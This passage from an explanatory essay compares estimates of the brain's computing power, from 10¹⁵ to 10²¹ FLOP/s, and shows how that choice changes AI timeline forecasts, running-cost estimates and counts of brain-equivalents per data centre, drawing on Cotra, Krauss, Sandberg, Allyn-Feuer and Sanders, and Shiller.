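Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so training takes 10²⁴ FLOPs if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10³⁰ if it does 10²¹. Cotra doubted that engineers could match the efficiency of human learning, so she put her median for this anchor at about 10²⁸ FLOPs and gave it only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

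Her neural network anchors are based on how AI models learn:

training FLOPs = model's FLOP/s × seconds per training example × number of examples

An example can last a second or several years, depending on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Larger models also need more examples. Another anchor adds up the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. The anchors range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOPs. Cotra gave 10 percent weight to the possibility that all of them are too low.

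Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains that her method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. The method is of little use to a forecaster who thinks the main obstacle is a missing idea.

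### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. Raising the brain estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would therefore push the forecast date back by about nine years, if the computation needed for training rose in proportion.

It could rise much faster than that, because a bigger model may also need more data. The table shows what happens if a model that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs 10¹³ one-second examples, a number chosen only for illustration, and if a model's size rises in proportion to the FLOP/s needed to run it.

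| Assumption about training data | Training FLOPs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Training FLOPs at 10²¹ FLOP/s | Delay at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of experience for either model | 10²⁴ | 10³⁰ | 9 years |
| Examples increase with the square root of model size | 10²⁸ | 10³⁷ | 13 years |
| Examples increase in proportion to model size | 10²⁸ | 10⁴⁰ | 17 years |

Fivefold growth may not last either, because it depends on developers spending more each year. Shiller cites an estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. If spending stopped growing, chip improvements alone would take nearly nine years to produce a tenfold increase in computing power, and more than fifty to cover the six orders of magnitude between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. Better algorithms, however, reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

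Converting the brain estimates into years also doesn't show which one is right, or whether a machine needs as much computation as a brain. Developers have already trained language models with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the lifetime anchor at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a date in the past, but those models can't do everything a person can.

### Krauss's 120 years

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used the brain's energy efficiency to argue that thinking computers were a long way off. He claimed that a computer with the processing and storage capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's total power consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillion times less. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

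Krauss didn't say how many operations per second he thought the brain performs, but Sandberg worked out what the argument implies. The world's computers used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, so:

10¹³ watts ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules per operation) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

With more efficient graphics processors, 10 terawatts would be enough for 10²² FLOP/s. Sandberg notes that both figures are higher than most published estimates, and that the only one he found in the same range was Thagard's count of proteins. He adds that graphics processors could already transcribe speech reasonably well. Recognising speech takes only a small part of the brain, but surely more than the hundred-billionth that 10²² FLOP/s would imply.

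Sandberg's main objection is that anyone who assumes how many operations the brain performs and then calculates the energy can get any answer they want. With 10¹⁵ operations per second and the same 25 nanojoules per operation, Krauss's computer would need 25 megawatts instead of 10 terawatts. Efficiency would then have to double about 21 times to bring the power down to 10 watts, which would take 64 years at Krauss's rate of one doubling every three years. Sandberg adds that efficiency had historically doubled every 1.57 years, which would reduce the wait to 33 years.

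The energy per operation matters just as much. One graphics processor that Sandberg mentions used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP, about 600 times less than his average for the world's computers. On that hardware, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 40 kilowatts. Reducing that to 10 watts would take 12 doublings of energy efficiency, or 19 years.

Even a correct version of this calculation would only predict when computers will be as energy-efficient as brains. A machine could match the brain's abilities decades earlier by using more electricity.

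Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, drew a much more optimistic conclusion from a similar comparison. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts, and that the Landauer limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules per FLOP. An ideal device would need only a hundredth of a watt to match the brain, so he concluded that physics doesn't rule out an ordinary consumer device with the same computing power. If the brain performed 10²¹ calculations per second, the device would need at least a kilowatt.

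### An estimate that AI would cost a million dollars an hour

The choice matters even more in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They list ten things that would have to happen by 2043, such as inventing the right algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding a major war, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4 percent. The least likely item, at 16 percent, is that running the AI becomes cheap enough.

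They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, near the top of the range they take from Carlsmith. They start from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and make two corrections. The first adds three orders of magnitude because Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. The second adds two more because a neuron also computes when it does not fire. They compare counting only the spikes to measuring a computer file by counting its 1s and ignoring its 0s.

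The objection to counting only spikes is fair against Cotra's 10¹⁵, but Carlsmith's range already allows for updating each neuron 100 to 10,000 times per second. The first correction relies on a network whose designers thought a smaller one would probably work. These arguments are good reasons to consider 10²¹ possible, but they only weakly support it as the best estimate.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their running costs on the H100 chip, which they expect to do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour at large scale. The power figures below use their estimate of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

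| Brain compute estimate | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $2.50 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10 | $25 | 14 kilowatts |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | $250,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 million | $2.5 million | 1.4 gigawatts |

Hardware available in 2023 was already cheap enough at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but at 10²¹, running costs would have to fall by a factor of 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that 100 million AI workers using a gigawatt each would consume about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the same workers would use about three times as much electricity as the world's data centres did in 2024.

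They give an 80 percent chance that AI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much, and divide the remaining 20 percent between amounts below and above that range. They also expect chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. Combining the two distributions gives the 16 percent.

If they had centred the same distribution on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the probability of this step would be about 66 percent by a rough recalculation, and the overall probability would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. Making enough chips, which they give a 46 percent chance, would also be easier, but even if it were certain, the overall probability would be only about 3.6 percent. The brain estimate therefore changes their answer by up to a factor of nine, but most of their pessimism comes from the other steps.

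### How many brains fit in a data centre

Two papers from 2026 use much lower figures. Shiller uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how many digital minds could exist by 2050. He describes it as the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's competence "in a brain-like way", although Carlsmith's main conclusion doesn't require the method to be brain-like.

Shiller also suggests 10¹⁴ for the "cognitive brain", which leaves out the parts that mainly regulate the body or control movement. He notes that people born with only one hemisphere can function normally. A lower figure makes sense for his question because he is counting minds, which don't need to perform surgery or play tennis.

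*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶, the logarithmic midpoint of its range. It justifies this by counting synaptic events as FLOPs and adjusting for Levy and Calvert's energy figures. But those figures don't give a conversion to FLOP/s, so 10¹⁶ is better understood as a convenient central value.

The next table shows how many brain-equivalents different amounts of computing would provide. A data centre with 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be somewhat smaller than the 100-megawatt site that NVIDIA specifies for 40,000 Rubin processors. The second and third rows use the *Cognitive Kardashev Scale*'s estimates, and the fourth uses Shiller's moderate scenario for AI chips.

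| Computing power | At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | At 10¹⁶ | At 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre with 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| All AI computing in 2024, 2 × 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s | 2 to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million | 2 to 10 |
| All of humanity's energy used for computing, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 20 billion | 2 billion | 20,000 |
| 0.1% of AI computing in 2050, 3 × 10²² FLOP/s | 30 million | 3 million | 30 |

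The same building could therefore hold the equivalent of a city's population or a tenth of one person.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* concludes that today's energy supply could support far more machine cognition than people use, so physical capacity isn't the constraint. That conclusion holds if the brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, all the energy humanity uses would run only 20,000 brain-equivalents on current hardware, so energy would be a severe constraint. The top of the paper's range for the brain is well below 10²¹.

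Shiller similarly concludes that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. His case depends less on estimates of the brain's computing power because he also uses AI models as units, which he thinks are a better guide to what future systems will need. Running Llama-2 7B, a small language model, at 100 tokens per second takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. For the much larger Llama-3 405B he gives 8 × 10¹⁴, but his formula of two FLOPs per parameter per token gives 8 × 10¹³. Correcting this would allow ten times as many minds of that size.

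### What forecasters use now

Brain compute matters less in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive than it did in 2020. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now bases its forecasts on the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. Forecasters can check these trends against new data every few months, whereas nobody has found a way to measure the brain's FLOP/s.

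A forecaster who uses the newer measures still has to decide what length of task or level of revenue would count as matching people, and the trends may not continue. But the forecaster doesn't have to choose between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s as estimates of the brain's computing power before extrapolating them. The brain figure could still affect the forecast indirectly, for example by making the forecaster more or less confident that progress will continue without much larger computers.
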